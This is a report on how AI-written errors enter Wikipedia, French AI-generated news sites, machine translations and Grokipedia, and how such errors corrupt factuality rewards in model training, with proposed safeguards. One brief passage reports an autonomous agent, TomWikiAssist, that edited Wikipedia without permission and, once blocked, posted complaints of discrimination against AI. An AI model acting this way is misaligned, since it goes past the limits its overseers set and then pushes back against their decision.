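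A claim may be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. But converting Wikipedia to plain text usually removes the footnotes, so a verifier can't tell a well-supported sentence from one that a model guessed.

Models may also learn model-written errors unusually easily from a factuality reward. If a model writes a false date from memory, at least one model already tends to give that date, and others that learned from similar text may share the tendency. The date is therefore likely to be an active wrong label as soon as it enters the reference corpus. A year that a person mistypes may be one that no model would ever give. Nobody has measured how often model-written dates become active wrong labels, but 100 of them could do more damage in training than 100 random typing errors.

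### Human sentences with AI-written sources

Suppose an editor reads on a local news site that a bridge opened in 1913 and adds the date to an encyclopedia in her own words. An AI-text detector will correctly classify her sentence as human-written. But if a model wrote the news page, the date is only as reliable as that model, and readers can't tell this from the wording of the encyclopedia article.

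Next, a French technology news site, has been compiling a list of French-language news sites that appear to be mostly AI-generated. The list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article Next wrote with Wikimédia France. Some of that growth probably reflects better searching, because readers have reported more than 5,000 suspected sites through Next's browser extension.

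Wikipedia cites many of these sites. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from the French research service Inist-CNRS, French Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the listed sites, or about 14 per site. Even if every reference were in a different article, they would affect only about 1% of the edition's more than 2.5 million articles. But the references may not be spread evenly, and articles on subjects that few newspapers cover may depend more heavily on such sites.

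The count is reliable evidence of exposure if Next has identified the sites correctly. Its staff judge them by eye. In 2025 they gave Wikipedia's editors a first list of just over 800 AI-generated sites that Wikipedia cited, and the editors found no false positives when they checked it. That is reassuring, but the editors also have to judge sites by their appearance and may make the same mistakes.

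The count doesn't show how many of the 30,000 references support false claims. Many AI-written sites rewrite real journalism, and a rewritten story can still be accurate. Some links may also have once led to genuine publications whose web addresses later passed to new owners. To estimate how many references support false claims, someone would need to draw a random sample, recover each page as it was when the editor cited it, and check the claim against a source independent of the site.

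Rewriting also makes copies of one source look like independent sources, even when the copies are accurate. If three sites each use a model to rewrite the same newspaper report, an editor can cite all three without noticing that they share an origin.

Editors are likely to come across these sites because they are now common in French web searches. *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a press release from GESTE, a French association of online publishers, reports that 232 of the most prominent sites had 23 million visitors in April 2026, close to 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million the previous October. More than 60% of the traffic came from Google. Chatbots may add to the problem when editors use them to find references. Wunsch observed that they tend to choose free online pages over authoritative books and journals behind paywalls.

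Sources with a better reputation use models as well. Brooks and colleagues examined 8,326 press releases from United Nations offices in 60 countries. GPTZero rated less than 1% of releases from before 2022 as more likely than not to be AI-written, compared with 1.6% in 2022, 12.5% in 2023 and up to 20% in 2024. Translation into English may explain part of the increase, and officials may have checked the text carefully. But an editor who avoided every site on Next's list could still cite AI-written text.

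French volunteers are spending December 2026 cleaning up references to 31 AI-generated sites, one for each day of the month. At that rate, all 2,187 sites would take almost six years, and people would keep adding new references in the meantime. The volunteers could remove a large share of the references much sooner by starting with the sites that Wikipedia cites most, but someone would still have to decide whether to keep each sentence that a deleted reference supported.

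### Translation

The third route is machine translation, often done with good intentions. Someone notices that an article exists in French but not in Italian, so they publish a machine translation. Brooks and colleagues found that a leading contributor to Italian Wikipedia had created 57 articles that the detector Binoculars flagged but GPTZero did not. The contributor openly described them as translations from French. Detectors can therefore flag machine translations of human work as if a machine had composed them, although the two kinds of text carry different risks.

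A translated article carries over any errors in the original, and the translator can add more. A language model may turn "work on the bridge began in 1929" into a sentence about its opening, or add a detail that the original left out, while the footnote stays attached to the changed sentence. In early 2026, English Wikipedia's editors restricted paid translators who had relied on language models, after finding translations with swapped sources and added sentences that had no support. A reader who speaks only English would struggle to notice such errors, because the original article and its sources are in another language.

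Translation also makes agreement between language editions a weaker check. If a model translates a French article with the false date 1913 into English, German and Italian, a program that looks for contradictions between the four versions will find none. The Chinese company Baidu has gone beyond translating individual articles. In January 2026 it launched BaiduWiki, a translation of its Chinese encyclopedia into English, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, made with the help of AI tools.

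The smallest Wikipedia editions are the most exposed to AI-written text because they have few people who can review additions. Programs already produce a large part of some editions. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on automatic writing for Wikipedia, reports that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. A single user generated over a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition, and the quality of those articles is disputed.

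Most such articles come from simple programs that insert database entries into prewritten sentences. The practice goes back to a program that turned US census results into articles about towns. These programs copy any error in the database, and repeat any error in a prewritten sentence in every article that uses it, but they don't invent facts the way a language model can.

Scots Wikipedia shows that bad text can build up under thin supervision even without AI. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had spent years writing a large share of its articles, mostly in English with altered spellings. In November 2026 the edition still had only three administrators for about 34,000 articles. On Greenlandic Wikipedia, people who didn't speak the language added machine-translated text, some of it meaningless, and in 2025 the committee that oversees Wikipedia's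 language editions agreed to close the Greenlandic edition.

When a language has few books or news sites online, Wikipedia may provide much of the text on which developers train their models. Bad translations there can then make a model worse at the language itself, as well as wrong about facts. A model trained on faulty Greenlandic produces faulty translations, people who can't read Greenlandic paste them into Wikipedia, and the next model is trained on them. Other training data might include the correct version of a false date, but it may contain no alternative to an invented word in that language.

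### Wikipedia's rules and the people who apply them

English Wikipedia first made it easier to remove AI-written articles. Deleting an article normally takes about a week of discussion, but a rule adopted in August 2025 lets an administrator delete one immediately if it has unmistakable signs that a model wrote it and nobody reviewed it, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that bogus content should be as quick to delete as it is to generate. 林 reports that a high detector score alone is not enough to justify immediate deletion.

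This restriction protects innocent editors, but it also limits the rule mainly to catching careless work. Someone who deletes the chatbot's opening remark and checks that each reference exists will usually avoid immediate deletion, even if half the references don't support the text. The AI-written errors most likely to survive into a snapshot are therefore the ones that look most like ordinary encyclopedia writing.

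Wikipedia then introduced rules about writing, beginning with a guideline of 24 November 2025 against using language models to create new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover adding a model's paragraphs to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). On 20 March 2026, after a vote of 44 to 2, editors replaced it with a much broader ban.

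Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. The first lets editors ask a model for improvements to their own writing and accept some after review, as long as the model adds no content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a later wording that limits these improvements to "basic copyedits". The guideline warns that a model can go beyond what the editor asked for and change a sentence so that its sources no longer support it. The second exception lets editors use a model to translate an article from another language edition, subject to separate rules.

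Both exceptions are reasonable, but they make the ban harder to enforce. A detector may be unable to distinguish a permitted translation from a forbidden article, or a model's light corrections from its rewriting. Some people also write like language models. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors should therefore consider whether a text follows Wikipedia's core policies and what else the person has recently written, rather than reject it for its style alone.

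Volunteers have to apply the rules. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that reports about language models had been multiplying and that "editors were being overwhelmed". Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which contributors make enough effort that others don't have to clean up after them. A model changes that balance because it can write an article with 20 references in about a minute. If a volunteer needs three minutes to open and read each source, checking them takes an hour, and longer if some are in libraries or in languages the volunteer can't read.

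Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, described this work in an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on 21 October 2026. Volunteers used to look mainly for stock phrases, but now they also examine editing histories and check whether citations support the claims. One volunteer built an AI tool that looks for mismatches between claims and sources, though Lebleu cautioned that it makes mistakes too. When volunteers find a bad passage, the project's guide suggests checking the same person's other recent additions. This is sensible because people who use a model once tend to use it again, a pattern that Brooks and colleagues also noticed among their 45 articles.

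Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that AI agents could alert editors to news about obscure subjects, but that "you can't really trust it enough" to edit directly, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. He acknowledged that newer models make up less than older ones.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's Grokipedia uses Grok, a language model from the same company, to write or revise its articles, and readers can only suggest changes. Musk said he had instructed the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Grokipedia copied hundreds of thousands of them, which Wikipedia's licence permits. By the summer of 2026, its site map listed 5.9 million pages, comparable to the size of English Wikipedia.

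Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and now teaches journalism at Duke University, reviewed Grokipedia's two articles about him. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), he reports 32 errors in the 5,600-word article about his journalism, or about one every 175 words. He found none in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. The longer article had more opportunities for error, but at the same rate a 700-word article would have about four errors.

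Only seven of the 32 errors in the article were details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. Removing them would have left 25 errors, though fact-checkers often treat invention as the main danger of model-written text.

The other article merged Adair with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002. It credited the journalist with a 19-year career in the minor leagues and with managing the Chicago White Sox. A verifier using Grokipedia could retrieve this page and reward a model for saying that the founder of PolitiFact once hit 20 home runs in a season. Semnani and colleagues designed their program to check for confusion between people who share a name, but a simple factuality reward would treat the page as correct.

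Both articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok. A check by the same model that wrote the text is not very independent, because a gap in the model's knowledge can affect both steps. If Grok couldn't tell the two Bill Adairs apart while writing, it may well have failed to do so while checking.

Adair's review of two articles is useful for showing what kinds of mistakes get through, but it can't give an error rate for millions of articles. He knows his own life better than any outside reviewer would, so he probably found errors that the experts in Nature's study of Wikipedia and Britannica would have missed in a similar article. He also cites larger-scale research that found Grokipedia relying on low-credibility sources and sometimes leaning to the political right.

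Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding details in little-known corners of the web and adding context that Wikipedia often lacks. Wikipedia's article about him had no false statements, but it dwelt on trivial events, gave too little weight to important ones and included no criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find missing material. Omissions can also distort a factuality reward, since some verifiers penalise true claims that the reference leaves out. A model that searches for missing facts could therefore improve a reference, as long as a person reads the sources before adding the facts.

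Grokipedia's system for corrections has also failed for months. The researchers Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson suggested a simple, well-documented addition, that SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public in June 2026. Their suggestion stayed "in review", as did others' requests for the same change. The two researchers concluded that Grokipedia had stopped processing edits in April. Masnick (2026) quotes their account in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* and remarks that almost nobody had noticed. Updates resumed in late September.

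Effectively no errors were corrected during that time, so every error present in April was still there in September, along with every fact that had gone out of date. Copied articles also kept mistakes that Wikipedia's editors had since fixed. A verifier that searches the web could find the old version on Grokipedia and the corrected one on Wikipedia, with no simple way to tell which was newer.

Chatbots cite Grokipedia, though far less often than Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an article on the public relations trade site Everything-PR, reports that Ahrefs, a company that analyses web searches, counted 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia in AI answers and 356,200 of Grokipedia, or about 70 to 1. The totals depend on which chatbots and questions Ahrefs sampled, and the article is written for people who want to influence what chatbots say about brands. Still, hundreds of thousands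 of citations are enough to establish that chatbots retrieve Grokipedia's pages and show them to users as evidence.

When a chatbot cites a Grokipedia page, the citation shows only that the chatbot found the page when it searched. No public evidence yet shows that a developer has trained a released model on Grokipedia. It may well have happened, since the site is large, public and easy to copy, and developers rarely publish a full list of their training text.

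### From the encyclopedia into a trained model

AI-written text in Wikipedia has almost certainly reached trained models. Brooks and colleagues call Wikipedia a standard source of training data, and several percent of its new English articles were AI-written in August 2024. A developer who trained on a later snapshot would have included any of these articles that editors had not deleted. But a model can train on AI-written text without learning anything false from it. No one has published a case of a false claim passing from a model into a reference work and then into the answers of a model that learned it there.

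When a chatbot can search the web, it is easy to mistake a false claim it looked up for one it learned in training. Wiki Education reports Ross's observation that chatbots take up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles attractive to people who want to promote something. A chatbot that repeats a false claim a few days after someone adds it to Wikipedia has probably looked the article up. If it had learned the claim in training, it would still repeat it with web search turned off.

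A model that repeats an error from Grokipedia didn't necessarily learn it there. Grok confused two men called Bill Adair, and another model that had read about both could make the same mistake without having seen Grokipedia. Models share tendencies that make errors in model-written text easy for other models to learn and hard to trace.

To get around this difficulty, researchers could use Wikipedia's public editing history to collect false claims that models had written into articles and that editors later removed. They could then compare claims removed in the month before a snapshot with those removed in the month after it. The two groups should be similar in most respects, but only the second would be in the snapshot. A developer who had trained a model on that snapshot could ask the model about both groups, without web access. If it repeated claims from the second group more often, the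 difference would measure how much it had learned from the encyclopedia. Copies of the claims on other websites would make the comparison less reliable, so the researchers would need to search for them first.

The difference might be small after pretraining alone, because a false claim in one article is a tiny part of the training text. A developer who also used the snapshot for a factuality reward could run the test before and after training on that reward. If the difference grew, that would be the first direct evidence that a reward had entrenched errors that models had put into the reference work.

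## Safeguards in the reference corpus

Developers can check the reference corpus before training so that the model learns fewer false statements from the reward. Some tools for this exist, but researchers built most of them to help editors or combine databases, so using them in training is usually still just a proposal.

### Checking the source instead of the sentence

A verifier normally checks a claim only against the encyclopedia's sentence. A stricter one would also follow the footnote and check whether the cited source contains the claim. This would catch the error if an editor had typed 1913 by mistake when the cited newspaper report gave 1931 as the year the bridge opened. It would not help if the footnote led to the travel page, which gives 1913.

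*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes an early tool, SIDE. It turns a Wikipedia sentence and its context into search queries, searches 134 million web pages, and ranks the results alongside the existing source. If another page ranks higher, SIDE suggests it as a replacement. For the 10% of citations that SIDE rated least likely to support their claims, people preferred its suggestion 70% of the time, although they often disagreed with one another.

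Petroni and colleagues assumed that the Wikipedia claim was true and only needed a better source. This makes SIDE risky when the claim is an entrenched error. Given the false date of 1913, SIDE would search for pages with that date and might recommend the travel page.

Newer tools use a general language model to check citations. *AI Source Verification*, by the Wikipedia editor Alaexis, describes a script that classifies a cited claim as supported, partially supported or not supported. It catches about 70% of the citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of the good ones. If 40 of 1,000 citations were bad, the script would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag up to 144 good ones, so about five in six of its flags could be wrong.

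That means a lot of unnecessary reading for an editor, but a developer can tolerate the false alarms more easily. If the developer left all 172 flagged claims out of training, 12 of the remaining 828 would have bad citations, which is 1.4% instead of 4%. A claim with a bad citation may still be true, though, so these figures don't measure how many false claims the filter would remove.

Other recent tools have similar limits. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports 84% accuracy for SemanticCite, which sorts citations into four levels of support, and 68% for CiteGuard on a test of matching passages to the papers they cite, where people scored about 70%. Both tools need access to the source. *RefVerifier* (2026), which checks scientific manuscripts, linked claims to the right reference 86% of the time and took at most 6.3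 minutes per paper to extract claims and reach verdicts.

Lack of access to sources is a serious obstacle to checking Wikipedia's citations automatically. *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers plan their work, describes a trial on 300 edits from December 2025. The program could not return a verdict on almost half of the new citations because some had no web link, some sites blocked the program, and others required payment. A check that drops every such claim would favour free websites over books and paywalled newspapers, which is a mistake when many of the free sites are AI-written.

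The researcher running the trial also read the sources for 51 claims, all from editors with fewer than ten edits. About 30% of the claims had full support, 25% had partial support and 25% had none. Most of the others cited pages that were broken, paywalled or not in English. Experienced editors probably do better. Partial support was common because a sentence contained 4.5 pieces of information on average, so a verifier should check each piece separately.

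The introductions to Wikipedia articles are especially hard to check. An early version of *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* found that more than 80% of the claims in the introductions to biographies could not be traced to an accessible source, mainly because the supporting sentences further down the article had no footnotes of their own. That figure exaggerates the problem, since one footnote often covers a whole paragraph. Still, FEVER and HotpotQA both draw on introductions, so a strict rule requiring traceable sources would remove much of their material.

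In *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) present a program that identifies unfootnoted claims that need a citation. They tested it in ten language editions. A developer could use it to replace some of the "citation needed" warnings that are lost when Wikipedia is converted to plain text.

### Comparing the dates of claims and sources

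A source that supports a claim may have copied it from Wikipedia, and comparing dates can reveal this. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, and 林 mentions WikiBlame, a tool that helps find who added a passage. If the claim entered the article before the oldest source for it appeared, a developer could withhold the reward until someone finds an earlier source.

This rule would have flagged the "Brazilian aardvark", which entered Wikipedia in 2008 and gained newspaper sources in 2010. It would also have flagged the false release year of the Casio watch, which was on Wikipedia two years before the BBC repeated it. Flagging the minister's extra first name would have required comparing exact days, because newspapers printed it the morning after the edit.

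These cases show that the rule can work, but not how often it would reject good claims. Editors frequently add a fact from memory and cite a newer, independent book years later. Until someone measures how often the rule rejects good claims in a random sample of citations, it is only a proposal for training.

Checking that a source is older than the claim it supports can miss copying between language editions. Suppose a false date enters English Wikipedia in 2020, a magazine repeats it in 2023, and an editor adds it to French Wikipedia in 2024, citing the magazine. The magazine article is older than the French claim, so the French article passes the check. Catching the copying would require searching every edition for earlier versions of the claim, including reworded and translated ones.

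### Giving copies less than a full vote

When the dates are missing or unreliable, patterns in the data can still reveal copying. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a method based on the same idea teachers use to catch cheating. Two students who give the same strange wrong answer have probably copied, whereas a shared right answer may only mean that both knew it.

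The method uses three quantities. The error rate, ε, is the chance that an independent source is wrong about a fact. The number of possible false answers is n. The copying rate, c, is the chance that a copier takes a given answer from another source rather than supplying it independently. For one fact, the probabilities are

independent sources share the true answer: (1 − ε)²

independent sources share a false answer: ε² / n

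copying sources share the true answer: c · (1 − ε) + (1 − c) · (1 − ε)²

copying sources share a false answer: c · ε + (1 − c) · ε² / n

With ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the values that Dong and colleagues used in a test on bookstores, the results are:

| What two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
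| The same false answer | 0.04% | 16% | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7.2% | Divided by 5 |

If the chance of copying is 20% at first, one shared true answer raises it to 23%, while one shared false answer raises it to 99%. The 99% comes from multiplying the odds by 400, which assumes that all 100 false answers are equally likely. But two people might independently turn 1931 into 1913, because swapping two digits is an easy mistake. If half of all wrong answers about the bridge were 1913, sharing that date would multiply the odds by only about 8.

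The program starts with no record of which answers are false, so it first estimates who copied whom, counts the votes, treats the winning answers as true and estimates the copying again. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

Votes from copiers count for less because, as Bayes' rule implies, a copy adds little or no evidence. A source that copies 80% of its answers still supplies 20% itself, so its vote is worth 0.2. Suppose the encyclopedia and four websites that copied it give 1913, while the old newspaper and the town's own records independently give 1931:

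| | Votes for 1913 | Votes for 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Every source counts once | 5 | 2 |
| Copies count for 0.2 | 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 2 |

The discount narrowly reverses the majority. If the copying rate were 70%, the false date would have 2.2 votes and win. It would also win if the newspaper were the only independent source.

In the bookstore test, Dong and colleagues combined author lists from 877 online shops and compared the results with the covers of 100 books. Simple voting gave the right authors for 71% of the books, and discounting copied lists raised this to 83%. Also weighting shops by their estimated accuracy and allowing for similar spellings raised it to 89%. The running time rose from 0.2 seconds to more than three minutes, which is still short, but comparing every pair of sources on the web would take far longer.

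The method needs sources that share many facts. The researchers looked for copying only between shops that listed at least ten of the same books, so a travel site with one page about the bridge would give it almost nothing to compare. The method is also vulnerable to sources that are nearly always right. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, four colluding sources that were otherwise accurate were enough to make a single false answer win. A good encyclopedia and its copies are much like those four sources, except that nobody intends to deceive.

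A larger weakness appears when the copies form a majority. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) studied 13 AI agents built on five base models, then added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer. A program looking for shared errors took that answer as the truth, so it found none and was about 46% accurate. Grouping agents by their known base model kept accuracy at about 86%, however many artificial agents she added.

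Known origins are therefore safer to rely on than inferred ones, and a website's publisher can sometimes be identified. Next (2025) traced 251 prominent AI-generated news sites to 85 publishers. A verifier could count one vote per publisher instead of one per site, though this is untested, and different publishers may still rewrite the same story.

Discounting can also throw away good evidence when the largest family of related sources is the most accurate, as Wikipedia and its copies may well be for many subjects. On 10,000 exam questions, discounting raised the agents' accuracy from 67.4% to 70.7% because the largest family of agents was weak. In smaller groups of agents where the largest family was the most accurate, it usually lowered accuracy on three of the four tests. Berti-Equille found no reliable way to tell the two situations apart without known answers, but 20 known answers were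 enough to choose a single agent that beat every voting method on three of the tests. A developer with time to verify a few dozen facts might likewise do better by using them to choose between references.

Reports that are partly dependent should be only partly discounted. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to when each is right 65% of the time. They count as three if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the correlation between them is 0.3, and one if they are exact copies. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 744 cases, but this made its estimates worse when the reports were independent. A verifier that reads several web pages should therefore not assume that pages are copies just because they resemble each other.

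### Leaving out facts that the corpus disputes

If one article dates the bridge to 1913 and another to 1931, a developer can leave the date out of training. The exclusion has to apply to both answers, so that neither date raises or lowers a rollout's score. The model then keeps the preference it had before, and would go on answering 1931 most of the time.

CLAIRE, the program that Semnani and colleagues built to find contradictions, could supply the list of exclusions. Its false alarms would remove about three undisputed facts in every hundred, a small loss for a developer with plenty of training questions. Each check takes several searches and calls to a language model, but only the facts used in training need checking.

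CLAIRE ranks a contradictory fact above a consistent one only about 75% of the time on its test set. Even a perfect detector of contradictions would miss a false date that appears in only one article, or one that every article repeats. This filter would best protect famous facts, which appear in many articles, while the date of a small-town bridge would usually go unchecked.

Someone could also abuse the filter by planting a contradiction to stop a model from learning a true fact. That does less harm than planting a falsehood that earns a reward, but it would be worth watching for on political subjects. Semnani and colleagues didn't train a model with such a filter, so its effect on entrenched errors is unknown.

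### Choosing which copy to use

The program that makes a snapshot saves whichever version of an article is live when it reads the page. Suppose a vandal changes a date at 2:00 and an editor restores it at 2:10. If the program reads the article at 2:05, the false date goes into the snapshot. The error is gone from Wikipedia after ten minutes, but developers may train models on that snapshot for years.

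Few of these errors are present at any one moment. If people made 10,000 false edits a day and each lasted ten minutes, a snapshot would contain about 69 of them on average. A developer could remove most of these by taking two snapshots a month apart and keeping only statements that appear in both. This requires little beyond storage and a program that recognises reworded sentences, but it also removes true statements that editors added or updated during the month.

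An easy way to avoid most AI-written text is to use a snapshot from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But such a snapshot is now more than four years old, so it lists China as more populous than India and omits everyone who became notable later. It also contains errors that editors have since fixed. A snapshot from early 2022, for example, still includes the article about Alan MacMasters, the fictitious inventor of the toaster, which editors exposed as a hoax that July.

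Another proposal is to keep only statements that have survived many revisions. Each editor who reads a sentence and leaves it alone provides a little evidence for it. But many revisions come from programs or from people who fix a comma without reading the rest. The false claim that Angela Lansbury owned *Murder, She Wrote* survived for 17 years in an article that passed Wikipedia's strictest review.

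Choosing the wording that has survived the most revisions can also favour an error over its correction. When an editor corrects a date from 1913 to 1931, the false date may have survived 300 revisions and the true one none, so a program that selects this way could restore the false date. If a long-standing fact has recently been changed, the program should leave it out until someone checks it.

| Copy | Main advantage | Main risk |
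|---|---|---|
| From before late 2022 | Contains very little AI-written text | Lacks later events and corrections |
| Current | Includes recent events and corrections | Includes recent AI-written text and short-lived false edits |
| Only long-surviving statements | Leaves out most short-lived false edits | Leaves out new facts and keeps unnoticed old errors |

Combining an old copy of Wikipedia with a current one may work better than choosing between them. A bridge's opening date shouldn't change, so if the two copies give different years, at least one is wrong and a person can investigate. For facts that do change, such as populations and office holders, the developer would use the current copy. Comparing copies would not reveal an error that appears in both, and someone would still have to sort the facts that can change from those that cannot. These trade-offs follow from how Wikipedia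 works, but measuring them would require a training experiment.

### Blocking known AI-generated sources

Matching web addresses against a list is fast and takes little computing power. Wikipedia's Citation Watchlist, a volunteer script, marks citations to sites on such lists so that editors notice them. According to LaLIST, Wikimédia France and Next plan to stop editors from adding references to listed sites. A developer could use the same list to keep a verifier from retrieving these pages, or to leave out claims that have no other source.

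Lists of AI-generated sites go out of date quickly. Next's list contained 8,900 sites in December 2025 and nearly 20,000 in November 2026, so a developer still using the earlier version would have blocked fewer than half of the sites known by then. GESTE (2025) describes the list of AI-generated sites as inherently subject to change. A blocked publisher can register a new address, and lists of sites miss individual AI-written articles in respectable magazines.

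Blocking the source doesn't remove the claim either. If editors delete the footnote to the travel page but leave the sentence, a plain-text copy of the article still gives 1913. Deleting the footnote does help, because the next person who wants to correct the date no longer has to argue against a source.

A block can also remove true claims. Many listed sites rewrite accurate journalism, so editors should look for the original report before they delete anything. A block could affect the 30,000 references on French Wikipedia, but nobody has measured how much more accurate it would make the encyclopedia.

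### Sending errors back to human editors

Filtering protects one developer's model but doesn't correct the encyclopedia. If the developer also reports suspected errors to Wikipedia's editors, a correction can help readers and everyone who downloads a later copy.

There is some experimental evidence that flagging possible contradictions helps editors find them faster. Semnani and colleagues gave eight experienced editors a browser extension that highlights possible contradictions and links to the conflicting passages. Each editor spent 30 minutes with the extension on one article and 30 minutes without it on another, where they could use search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the extension. But the researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on ordinary articles could be smaller. They also didn't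 measure how many contradictions the editors corrected properly.

Volume is a problem because even the researchers' lowest estimate, 37.6 million contradictory facts, amounts to about 300 for each regular editor of English Wikipedia. Checks on new citations would add more. In December 2025, editors made 78,460 edits that added a citation through Wikipedia's visual editor, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. A program that could assess half of them would process nearly one per minute. Developers should therefore send editors a short list of well-documented errors, perhaps starting with those that the developers' own training rewards would teach to models.

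The main danger is that a model's mistakes enter the encyclopedia as corrections. In Bayer's test on featured articles, accepting every error ChatGPT alleged might have damaged up to 18 correct statements. 404 Media reports that when Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales used ChatGPT to review an article, editors replied that its output was full of mistakes. Wales has since said that the problem of AI models inventing information remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

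Wikipedia's editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an autonomous AI agent, for editing without permission, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). The agent then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI.

Training on the encyclopedia makes the danger worse. Suppose three articles wrongly give 1913 as the date of a bridge and a fourth correctly gives 1931. A model that has learned the false date from a factuality reward would flag the fourth article as wrong. If an editor accepts the report, the encyclopedia loses its last correct date and the contradiction that might have exposed the error.

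To prevent this, a report should show the editor both passages and an independent source, such as a scan of the old newspaper, without presenting the model's answer as evidence. Editors could also label changes that began with a model's report. If the model later turned out to have a systematic fault, they could find and review every change it had prompted.

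## Safeguards in the reward

Even a careful check of the reference corpus leaves some errors, and an ordinary factuality reward counts those errors as true. Developers can also change the reward so that any single statement in the reference has less influence on what the model learns. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly against models that guess or verifiers that make mistakes, and rarely against a reference that contains errors.

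### A score between right and wrong

A reward with only two values counts every claim as right or wrong, even when the evidence is missing or disputed. A score of zero, meant to be neutral, can still penalize an answer under GRPO, which compares each rollout's score with its group's average. If the average is 0.6, a score of 0 makes the answer less likely. To keep an unsettled claim from having any effect, the developer has to leave it out of the calculation. If a reference supports six of an answer's ten claims, contradicts two and doesn't settle the other two, the score is 6/8 instead of 6/10. A model could exploit this by adding claims that nobody can check, so the developer would also need to limit how many an answer may contain.

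Abstention is a different kind of neutral case, because there the model declines to make a claim at all. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B then did on CRAG's test questions when it also received retrieved documents:

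| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 1, 0 or −1, with 0 for declining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| The same, but −0.5 for declining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| The same, but +0.5 for declining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The two-valued reward taught the model to guess because it scored a refusal the same as a mistake. When declining scored 0 points, wrong answers fell by more than half, and the model answered more questions correctly than before training. Without retrieved documents, the benefit came entirely from declining. Wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average across four question sets, while correct answers slipped from 32.1% to 31.0%.

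Long answers are harder, because a model that declines the whole question also withholds the parts it knows. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its average combined score for accuracy and detail in long answers from 65.6 to 30.2. In the study's method, the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and builds the answer from the reliable steps. This raised the score to 69.1. However, the training labels came from web searches, so a step with a false date would count as reliable if the search results repeated that date.

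### Why abstention doesn't stop a rewarded error

Abstention helps when the model would otherwise give a wrong answer that the verifier marks as wrong. In the bridge example, the verifier marks the false year, 1913, as correct. The table applies the 1, 0 and −1 reward to two groups of eight rollouts. The early group has five answers of 1931, two refusals and one answer of 1913. The later group has two answers of 1931, two refusals and four answers of 1913.

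| Answer | Reward | Advantage in the early group | Advantage in the later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (true) | −1 | −0.71 | −1.51 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.71 | −0.30 |
| 1913 (false) | +1 | +2.12 | +0.90 |

At first, training makes refusals more common, which might look like growing caution, but it favours the answer 1913 even more strongly. Once answers of 1913 outnumber answers of 1931, training also discourages refusals. The same mechanism is useful when the reference is right. Wei and colleagues found that, as they had intended, refusals became rarer in groups where at least one answer counted as correct.

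When the reference has the wrong year, a larger penalty for errors would make things worse, because the penalty falls on the true year. A developer therefore can't tell from a lower rate of wrong answers whether the model has become more cautious about the reference's mistakes.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often a verifier makes mistakes, a formula can cancel their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two corrections. One of them, the backward correction, changes the reward so that it is right on average. If r is 1 when the verifier accepts an answer and 0 when it rejects one, this requires

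corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

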